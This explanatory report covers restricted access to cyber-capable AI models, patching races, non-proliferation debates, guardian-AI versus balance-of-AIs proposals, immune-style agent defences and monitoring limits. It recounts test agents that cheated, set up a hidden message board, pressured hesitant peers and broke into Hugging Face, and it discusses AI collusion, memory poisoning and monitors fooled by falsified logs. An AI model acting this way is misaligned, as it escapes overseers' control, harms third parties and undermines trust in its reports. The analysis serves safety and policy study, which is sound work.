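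Access also depended on one government. By June Anthropic had released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, to vetted partners. It had also released a public version, Fable 5, which passes some risky requests to a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains. Cyber Security News reports that Anthropic unexpectedly suspended access on 12 June, after the US government issued an export control directive covering both models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. Defenders who relied on Mythos 5 could therefore lose it whatever their own conduct, and two hundred defenders with one supplier could all lose access at once.

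### Access in tiers

OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. As it prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company gave full use of the model's cyber capabilities to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reports that they included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but that OpenAI declined to name the companies. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether it had chosen well.

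By the end of November both companies had formal tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
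| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work with fewer refusals, though usually not on Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra, and access to special cyber models |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a large difference between Blue and Red in an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0% of the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's ordinary model at the time, completed 1.5%. Blue access raised that only to 2.0%, because it removed the filters around the model but the model itself still refused.

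Researchers who work alone are at a disadvantage in both programmes. OpenAI does not take applications for Red from individuals. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets volunteers and independent researchers apply for its lowest tier, and aims to decide within two days, but that tier does not cover writing exploits. To get access for writing exploits, a small testing firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and evidence of recent work. These checks are reasonable, but they favour established firms over skilled newcomers.

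The companies have their own interests in deciding who gets access. Fortune describes defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue for OpenAI. A company that sells to the defenders it approves has reason to favour large customers and, if it fears a scandal, to refuse unfamiliar applicants. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion, and it reviews applications for its top tier with the US government. When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be a better home for such projects.

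Both companies have also found ways to give defenders a model's results without giving them direct access to the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announces that the company will build its models into security companies' products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when a malicious user can steer the model directly. Anthropic's business customers can therefore have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, but cannot ask it for an exploit.

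This would suit the water company, which needs only a repair. But an attacker might submit a copy of open-source code that other people run, and learn where its flaws are. The safeguard therefore depends partly on checking who owns the code.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In an update to *Project Glasswing* on 22 May 2026, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

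Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its figures show where the work slowed down:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model suspected a serious flaw | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| It was real | 1,587 |
| It was both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic points out that it had reported many of them recently, and that maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Many maintainers are volunteers, like the overworked maintainer of xz Utils, and they were also receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written reports from other people.

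Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Many of those flaws may have been minor, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic offers the plausible explanation that these companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for a volunteer. Repairs may depend more on who controls the code than on which model finds the flaws.

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to some Daybreak Red customers on 5 November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* summarises reports that the model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, months after Mozilla had fixed the earlier 271. Some of the new flaws may have been in newer code, but the result suggests that one model can miss many flaws that another would find, which is a reason for defenders to use models from more than one company.

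The same article gives two accounts of OpenAI's work on Linux. CyberScoop reported that the model had written exploits for 948 flaws in the central part of the system, while TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 potential issues for $1.2 million. That is about $1,300 per issue, so a large company can now afford to find flaws, as can a well-funded attacker with an equally good model.

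### How long the head start lasts

The best public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026. The paper compared two leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models released earlier. On 70 short tasks, the better one, GLM-5.2, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

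The simulated network had no defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI also warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a later open-weight model from China still trailed the leading American systems. However, an attacker who stole a closed model's parameters would not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

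Defenders need time to write a patch and more time to get people to install it. Anthropic found that writing a patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* studied flaws that attackers were already known to exploit, which owners have the most reason to fix. Organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of these flaws, and about 8% were still open after a year. Attackers typically began exploiting such flaws on a large scale within five days.

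Suppose finding, checking and reporting a flaw takes a month, writing the patch takes two weeks, and half the unpatched machines then get the patch every 55 days. The table shows the share of machines still unprotected when attackers get an equally good model.

| Length of the head start | Search begins at once | Search begins 60 days later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 38% | 81% |
| 7 months | 12% | 26% |
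| 10 months | 4% | 8% |

The last row is too optimistic. By this formula, only 1% would remain unprotected after a year of patching, but Verizon found 8%. Some machines get no updates because their owners have forgotten them, or because a hospital can't switch off a scanner that patients need.

With a four-month lead, early access therefore protects mainly the organisations that have it. A bank that finds a flaw in its own website can fix it the same week, which immediately makes its customers safer. Firefox can update automatically. But when a partner finds a flaw in software used by 10,000 hospitals and factories, thousands of them may still be open to attack when the lead ends.

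Publishing a patch also starts a second, shorter race between attackers and the people installing it. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the developers changed. Exploiting a known flaw usually takes less skill than finding an unknown one, so a weaker model may be enough. A patch can therefore increase the danger for a while to an organisation that installs updates slowly, even though it protects everyone who installs it promptly. This is why Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw, though by Verizon's figures more than half of machines would still lack the patch at that point.

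Installing updates faster can protect more machines than a longer head start. In the example above, extending the head start from four months to seven reduces the unprotected share from 38% to 12%. Keeping the four-month head start but halving the number of unprotected machines every 20 days, instead of every 55, reduces it to about 7%. Customers and their suppliers could speed up installation without access to a restricted model, though they would need to test updates on a few machines first to avoid another outage like the one CrowdStrike caused.

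### Keeping the capability scarce

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for non-proliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want states to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as states restrict nuclear material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would protect their models' parameters from theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse.

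The strongest argument for this is that releasing a model's parameters is irreversible. A company can close a customer's account or improve its filters, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Safeguards inside the file are weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model that AISI tested, refused a task, it usually complied after the testers asked just a few more times. Restricting such releases would lengthen the head start and give hospitals longer to install patches.

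Keeping this capability scarce would also become harder every year. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that the first developer to reach a capability spends a great deal, and others can then reproduce it more and more cheaply. A government would therefore have to control a growing number of people who need less and less equipment.

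Running these models has become cheap. By AISI's figures, one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Training a new model costs far more, so control over chips could still delay the first open-weight copy, but not later ones.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants society to use it to prepare. Anthropic's reasoning is similar. In June 2026 the company expected many others to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

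Toner's position allows restricting a new model at first, so she and the advocates of non-proliferation could agree on a release like Glasswing. They disagree about what should happen when another developer is ready to publish an equally capable model. Non-proliferation requires somebody to have authority over that developer, which may be in another country. Preparation requires the hospitals to be ready by then, and the figures on patching suggest that many would not be. Toner is probably right that a lasting monopoly isn't feasible, but her alternative works only if somebody uses the buffer to prepare, and much of the money in 2026 went into finding flaws rather than fixing them.

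### Living with attackers who have the same tools

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) distinguishes measures that avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them, or remedy the harm afterwards. For example, a law against selling hacking services avoids some attacks, and a patch defends against them. A water company that keeps offline copies of its data and practises running its pumps by hand can recover from an attack that gets through.

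People who concentrate on finding flaws can easily undervalue remedies. The water company can practise running its pumps by hand without access to any model, and the practice will help against every flaw, including ones that nobody has found, as well as after an ordinary power cut. But a small company may not be able to afford spare staff for an emergency that might never come, and much of the harm from a failure would fall on its customers.

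Advocates of open-weight models think small defenders also need the tools themselves. An organisation can run such a model on its own computers, without sending confidential code to another company, and nobody can withdraw it. The suspension of June 2026 showed that withdrawal is a real risk. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

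Their complaint is a good argument for loosening restrictions on a model once attackers have something as capable. From then on, refusing a defender's request mostly hurts the defender. It is a much weaker argument for publishing the parameters of the strongest model on the first day, because attackers would get it too while most machines were still unpatched.

Access rules could therefore depend on how far open-weight models are measured to lag behind restricted ones. If AISI found that an open-weight model could do what Mythos Preview did in April, companies would have little reason to keep those abilities from an independent researcher. Newer and stronger models could stay restricted. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction by letting individuals apply to use recent Mythos models for defensive work. The price per million input tokens (the units of text a model reads) has also fallen,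 from $25 for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

### A national immune system with local cells

In *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), Ali Nouri, a former president of the Federation of American Scientists, proposes another defence that does not depend on finding flaws first. He wants the United States to build a "digital immune system", in which AI models inside power grids, hospitals and DNA-making machines would learn what normal activity looks like, then detect and stop departures from it, often before any person noticed. He argues that export controls and companies' safeguards cannot keep up with a technology that is easy to copy.

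Although his system is called "national", it would be only partly centralised. Federal agencies would pay for research. A coalition of standards bodies, security agencies and companies would set standards, build model versions of the software and test them. Each power company or laboratory would run its own defender, which could act without asking the federal government. As in the body, detection and action would be local, but the defenders would share much of their design.

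The approach is useful in the months before a patch is available or installed, because a defender that notices strange behaviour at a substation doesn't need to know which flaw the attacker used. It also helps organisations that didn't get early access. Nouri wants public support for small utilities, schools and local governments.

But he hardly discusses the known weaknesses of such defences, such as learning to accept an intruder present during training. False alarms would also do harm when the software can act on its own. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If each had a defender that wrongly shut something down once every ten years, the country would have about 14 needless shutdowns a day.

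The tested model version could also create a monoculture, because small utilities can't evaluate software themselves and would sensibly choose it. Certifying several independently written versions would reduce this risk but cost more.

Defenders are also short of people. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. These credits pay for the use of AI models, but a water company with one part-time technician may also need someone to replace the 2009 program, test the new one and be there on the night it goes into service.

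## One AI guardian or many AI systems that check one another

The AI defenders in Nouri's digital immune system would need supervision themselves, and people may be unable to supervise them if AI systems come to think faster and better than humans. One plan is for a single trusted AI, or its owner, to prevent every other AI from causing a catastrophe. The alternative is for many AI systems with different owners to check one another.

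### Plans for a guardian

Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. A singleton could end arms races, but it would be a single point of failure.

In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary guardian he called an "AI nanny". It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to surveillance systems worldwide and in control of a large force of robots. It would keep people from building dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, until they understood them better. Its designers would strongly inhibit it from changing its goals or doing things that most people would oppose. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.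 In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, officials decide how to respond to behaviour that software flags, but the nanny would decide for itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a narrower idea called a "pivotal act", one large intervention that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. In 2022, he gave the example of an AI that designs microscopic machines to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He meant this only to show how much power such an act requires, and said he wouldn't recommend it.

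These plans respond to the fear that somebody careless will eventually build a dangerous AI, however careful the leading developers are. Suppose ten developers each build a powerful AI, and each AI has an independent 5% chance of having catastrophic goals. If one bad AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is about 40%, so a single guardian with a 5% chance of bad goals would be much safer. But if the good AIs can restrain the bad ones whenever at least half of the ten are good, a catastrophe requires at least six bad AIs, and the chance of that is about 1 in 360,000. The risk would be much higher if all ten shared a flaw. The choice between the designs therefore depends mostly on whether AI systems can restrain one another and how independent they are.

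### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2022 that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. Such plans usually involve using AI to shut down other projects by force, for example by wiping rivals' data, destroying their chips or threatening them. Critch thinks an organisation with this aim would struggle to hire people who object to it. Those who joined would have reason to distrust one another, because they would have to agree on who would use the AI and for what. Other developers would also have less reason to cooperate and more reason to race.

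Critch also argues that even if the world needs some change after which nobody can build a catastrophic AI, it doesn't follow that one developer must make that change alone. A developer could show governments and other companies convincing evidence of the danger, and they could then restrict the technology lawfully. Critch calls this kind of joint effort a pivotal process.

Defenders of the pivotal act can reply that the world may not respond in time. In 2022 they could point out that governments had kept funding risky virus research even after Covid-19. This is a fair reason to be pessimistic about institutions, but it doesn't answer Critch's point that rivals may react as soon as they hear of the plan, whether or not the AI ever works.

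A pivotal act also requires an AI that can break into well-guarded systems or destroy equipment worldwide. If the developer has misjudged the AI's goals, using it to prevent a catastrophe could cause one.

### Civilisation as a superintelligence

Peterson and colleagues argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence. They borrow a thought experiment in which somebody puts a pond in one box, a person in another and an industrial civilisation in a third, then passes problems in through a window and offers rewards for solving them. The pond's algae can turn light into chemical energy but do little else. The person can solve many more problems, and the civilisation vastly more than the person. Civilisation's intelligence grows as machines join it.

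Civilisation has no single goal. It consists largely of people and organisations making requests of one another, and they usually agree only when they expect to benefit. Peterson and colleagues think civilisation therefore tends, imperfectly, to change in ways that help some people without harming others. Anyone designing a single AI to rule in humanity's interest would first have to work out what humanity wants, which philosophers have disagreed about for thousands of years. Peterson and colleagues compare the search for a perfect AI ruler to political philosophy's old question of who should rule, which Karl Popper thought was the wrong one to ask.

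They accept Bostrom's view that a sudden takeover by one AI is more likely than a gradual change. But they argue that designers who can give the first such AI the right goal can also prevent it from taking over. They say the designers should then let different parties deploy many such systems at the same time, for many purposes. Drexler had suggested something similar in 1986, writing that since institutions control other institutions, "AI systems can control AI systems".

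This is a good reply to anyone who proposes to build a guardian, because a designer who can't stop an AI from seizing power can't safely put it in charge. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky, who worries about a careless developer coming later. The reply also depends on the leading developer voluntarily giving up its lead.

Peterson and colleagues add that companies and states are already superintelligences, and that civilisation has largely survived them. However, companies and states need workers, some of whom refuse orders or leak secrets, and they can do many things only at human speed. A group of AI systems might have neither limitation. Powerful states have also at times kept a rough balance among themselves while conquering weaker societies, so a balance among AI systems would not necessarily protect humans.

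The Foresight paper acknowledges part of this problem. If AI surpasses people at every kind of work, human labour may lose most of its economic value, though owners of capital could become extremely rich. The paper proposes an "Inheritance Day" on which everyone would receive tradable rights to unclaimed resources in space. These rights would protect people only as long as the AI systems respected property.

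Respect for property would depend on computer security. Peterson and colleagues point out that only other systems' enforcement mechanisms can hold an AI at large to agreed rules, and these mechanisms are no more secure than the computers they run on. They say most of the techniques needed for secure computers have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but using them would mean rebuilding software worth trillions of dollars. A small company has little reason to start, because attackers prefer larger targets, and by the time it is large it can afford to manage its insecurity instead of fixing it. Peterson and colleagues hope secure systems can grow gradually inside existing ones, much as buildings gain earthquake protection when codes require owners to add it during renovations.

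### How a balance could fail

A balance of AI systems could break down if one of them pulled far ahead. Suppose ten systems start out equal, and one doubles its capability every three months while the other nine double theirs every four. After a year the leader is twice as capable as each rival. After a little over three years it is more capable than all nine combined. Capabilities don't add up so neatly, and rivals can copy a leader's methods, but a system that grows slightly faster than the others can eventually overwhelm a large coalition.

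In mid-2026, closed models were four to seven months ahead of open-weight models on hacking tasks. That lead would not let one system overpower everyone else today, but it might if AI systems did most AI research themselves and a few months brought as much progress as several years do now.

The other danger is that the AI systems would collude. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that if 20 superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, they would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. They might be able to inspect one another's code and so make promises that each could verify, which humans could not do.

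In a 2019 report, Drexler argued that designers can make collusion between AI systems difficult by giving them different training and knowledge, assigning them separate roles, such as proposing and criticising plans, and preventing them from remembering earlier exchanges. These precautions are sensible, but they work only if the systems can't find a way to communicate that their designers overlooked.

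### Immune-inspired designs

Several researchers have proposed ways for AI systems to check themselves or one another. Reis and La Cava note that some researchers look for misaligned behaviour in AI models by studying inputs and outputs, while others study the activity inside the model. Tests of behaviour can miss a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Looking inside may reveal signs of deception, but it works mostly for concepts that researchers already know how to recognise, and it can fail on unfamiliar inputs. They want developers to combine the two approaches, as the body combines several kinds of immune cell. Their proposal is a set of design principles, not a tested system.

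*Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence built into individual AI agents, which are systems that act on their own and can use other software. The design has six layers, including hardware that proves an agent's identity, barriers that keep some operations out of its reach, and quick fixed rules. Agents would also develop and share with each other "vaccines", which are rules or small changes to the model that block a newly discovered attack.

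Before an agent used a vaccine, a "thymus simulator" would test it on harmless behaviour and reject it if it blocked more than a set share, typically between 1% and 5%. A vaccine that passed could therefore still block 10 to 50 harmless actions a day for an agent that took 1,000. Shen and colleagues also require each vaccine to carry a signature proving its origin. But a genuine signature does not make a vaccine safe, and automatic sharing could spread a faulty one to every agent, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty file.

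Researchers have tested the attacks more thoroughly than this defence. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which three false records planted in an agent's memory controlled its choice of tools more than 70% of the time. They call their design a conceptual framework and say they have not yet run large experiments on it.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, which Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, draws more on markets than on immunology. They think general intelligence may first appear in a group of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. Testing each agent separately would then miss what the group can do. They propose controlled markets in which agents have reputations and trade with one another, people can audit the records, and contact with the outside world is restricted.

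One objection to AI defenders modelled on immune cells is that they might lack the recognised place that immune cells have in the body. The body feeds immune cells and, except in autoimmune diseases, does not attack them. A cloud company that found an unfamiliar AI agent on its servers might shut it down without knowing that it was a defender.

The problem would be worse if the defenders had to copy themselves to keep up with hostile agents that did the same. Defenders would use some of their computing power for useful work, so they would probably multiply more slowly. If the two groups started out equal in number, and hostile agents doubled every 24 hours and defenders every 30, hostile agents would outnumber defenders 16 to 1 after 20 days. Copying errors could also turn some defenders into attackers, much as immune cells can become leukaemia.

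People could give defenders a recognised status by paying for their computing and cutting off hostile agents. A trusted organisation could also issue each defender a signed permit that expired after a fixed time. A thief who stole a 30-day permit at a random moment could use it for 15 days on average, compared with 12 hours for a one-day permit. But with one-day permits, every defender would have to stop if the issuer went offline for two days. Defenders spread over millions of machines could therefore still depend on one central body for permission to operate.

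### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate found a way to communicate, then attacked another company together. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

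OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and these agents began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them set up a message board on a server that all of them used to install software. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

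The agents divided up the work. While it was active, one of them sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and some of the agents that accepted its assignments passed parts of them on to others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of success but might give the others useful information. On 11 July the group broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI was scoring their tasks.

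About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined, although agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. These figures cover only the agents that found the board, and most of the agents OpenAI launched never found it.

Some agents did refuse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that walked away, one that objected to a plan to email a stranger for access to data, and some that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Others gave way to their peers. One recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

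Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model how harmful behaviour spreads through a group of agents. If each agent that misbehaves leads *η* others on average to do the same, and *η* is below 1, each initial case leads to an average of 1/(1 − *η*) cases, including itself. With an *η* of 0.75 that is four cases, but at 1 or above the spread has no natural limit. Dividing freely mixing agents into *m* isolated groups divides *η* by *m*, so four groups would reduce an *η* of 3 to 0.75. OpenAI had tried to isolate every agent, but the shared server connected them again. Nagaraj and Lee add that technical separation isn't enough if agents can still persuade one another.

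The attack is weak evidence against the balance that Peterson and colleagues want, because all the agents had one owner, most of the activity came from a single internal model, and nobody had asked any of the agents to watch the others. It is much stronger evidence that each agent's ability to refuse is not enough to create a system of checks and balances.

An agent's refusal protects other people only if that agent can also stop the other agents or warn somebody. If 40 of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack, and each had an independent 5% chance of alerting a person, the chance of at least one alert would be 87%. Raising an alarm is a best-shot good, so a reliable way for agents to report one another could be valuable even if most never used it. But agents that follow their peers don't act independently, and a group that has begun to cooperate may persuade the last few to keep quiet.

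### How people found and stopped it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board. In early July, the company rebuilt the shared server after an outage, which erased the board. The leaders who handled the outage did not know that agents had been using the server to communicate. Agents soon created a new board.

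Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the attack slowed. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's own network, where agents were still breaking into other systems. OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day it connected them to the attack on Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

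OpenAI's monitors, which check the reasoning that models write as they work, could have raised the alarm, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the records and concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company did this analysis itself, after using what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors.

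A single authority could halt every agent, and OpenAI began to do so the day its alert went off, but the company had not been watching. Hugging Face, a separate company, had shut the agents out of its systems six days earlier. Separate ownership therefore provided a check that OpenAI's monitoring did not. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and the agents continued their attack inside OpenAI.

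OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The company eventually wants software to shut down such activity automatically.

### How much another monitor adds

Whoever runs the monitors, a natural way to improve them is to add more. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this has a limit if the monitors make related errors. Suppose *N* monitors each give a noisy estimate of how dangerous an agent's behaviour is, each estimate has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is

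σ² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*).

As *N* grows, the monitors' separate errors cancel out, but the shared part, *r*σ², remains. The table shows how many fully independent monitors would do as well.

| Monitors | No correlation | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 |

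With a correlation of 0.3 between monitors, even a million of them are worth less than four independent ones. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, adding a fifth monitor that reads the same activity log as the other four achieves almost nothing, because all five would miss anything hidden by falsifying that log. Copies of one AI model could read five different logs and still share the model's blind spots, so the same mathematics would apply to them. The theorem does not show how correlated real AI monitors are, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative.

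Studies of AI models suggest that the correlation between their errors may be substantial. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement may reflect mistakes in the answer key, and 60% is not a value of *r* for the formula. Still, the results suggest that monitors from two suppliers are less independent than one might expect.

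A more direct study by Shashwat Goel and colleagues the same year found that AI models used as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for how capable those models were. It also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. If that trend continues, AI supervisors will become less independent as people rely on them more.

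METR faced a version of this problem in its own investigation. It had a few days to examine over a thousand very long transcripts, so it gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers found that it missed some misconduct, which they blamed mostly on the complexity of the records. Without a comparison using an unrelated model, nobody can tell whether shared blind spots contributed.

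Related errors make detection slower, but monitors can make up some of the lost time by checking repeatedly. Repeated checks don't help when no monitor can detect the problem. Nagaraj and Lee imagine a coding agent whose monitors all count how many files it deletes, without checking which ones. If the agent switches from deleting scratch files to deleting a company's main code at the same rate, these monitors won't detect the change, however many there are. A monitor that reads file names would detect it, but in a majority vote among ten monitors, the nine that count deletions would outvote it. A monitor that checks something few others check must therefore be able to raise an alarm alone, even though this means more false alarms.

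Monitors also have to be fast enough. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a trading agent starts building a position that will exceed its limit in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second takes about 3.5 seconds on average to collect enough evidence that something is wrong. If the same monitor checks every 30 seconds, it takes over 17 minutes. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would be far too slow for such an agent, which is a reason to let software stop the agent first and have people review the decision afterwards.

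If an agent can do something irreversible in a single step, even the fastest monitor that only watches will detect it too late. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that nothing done while the agent is running can then reduce the risk, and that its developers have to remove its ability to take that step beforehand. This follows from their assumption that the step is instantaneous and that no monitor can intercept it. A developer could make interception possible by having the agent wait for approval before each such step, but if copies of the agent's own model gave the approval, they might share its mistake.
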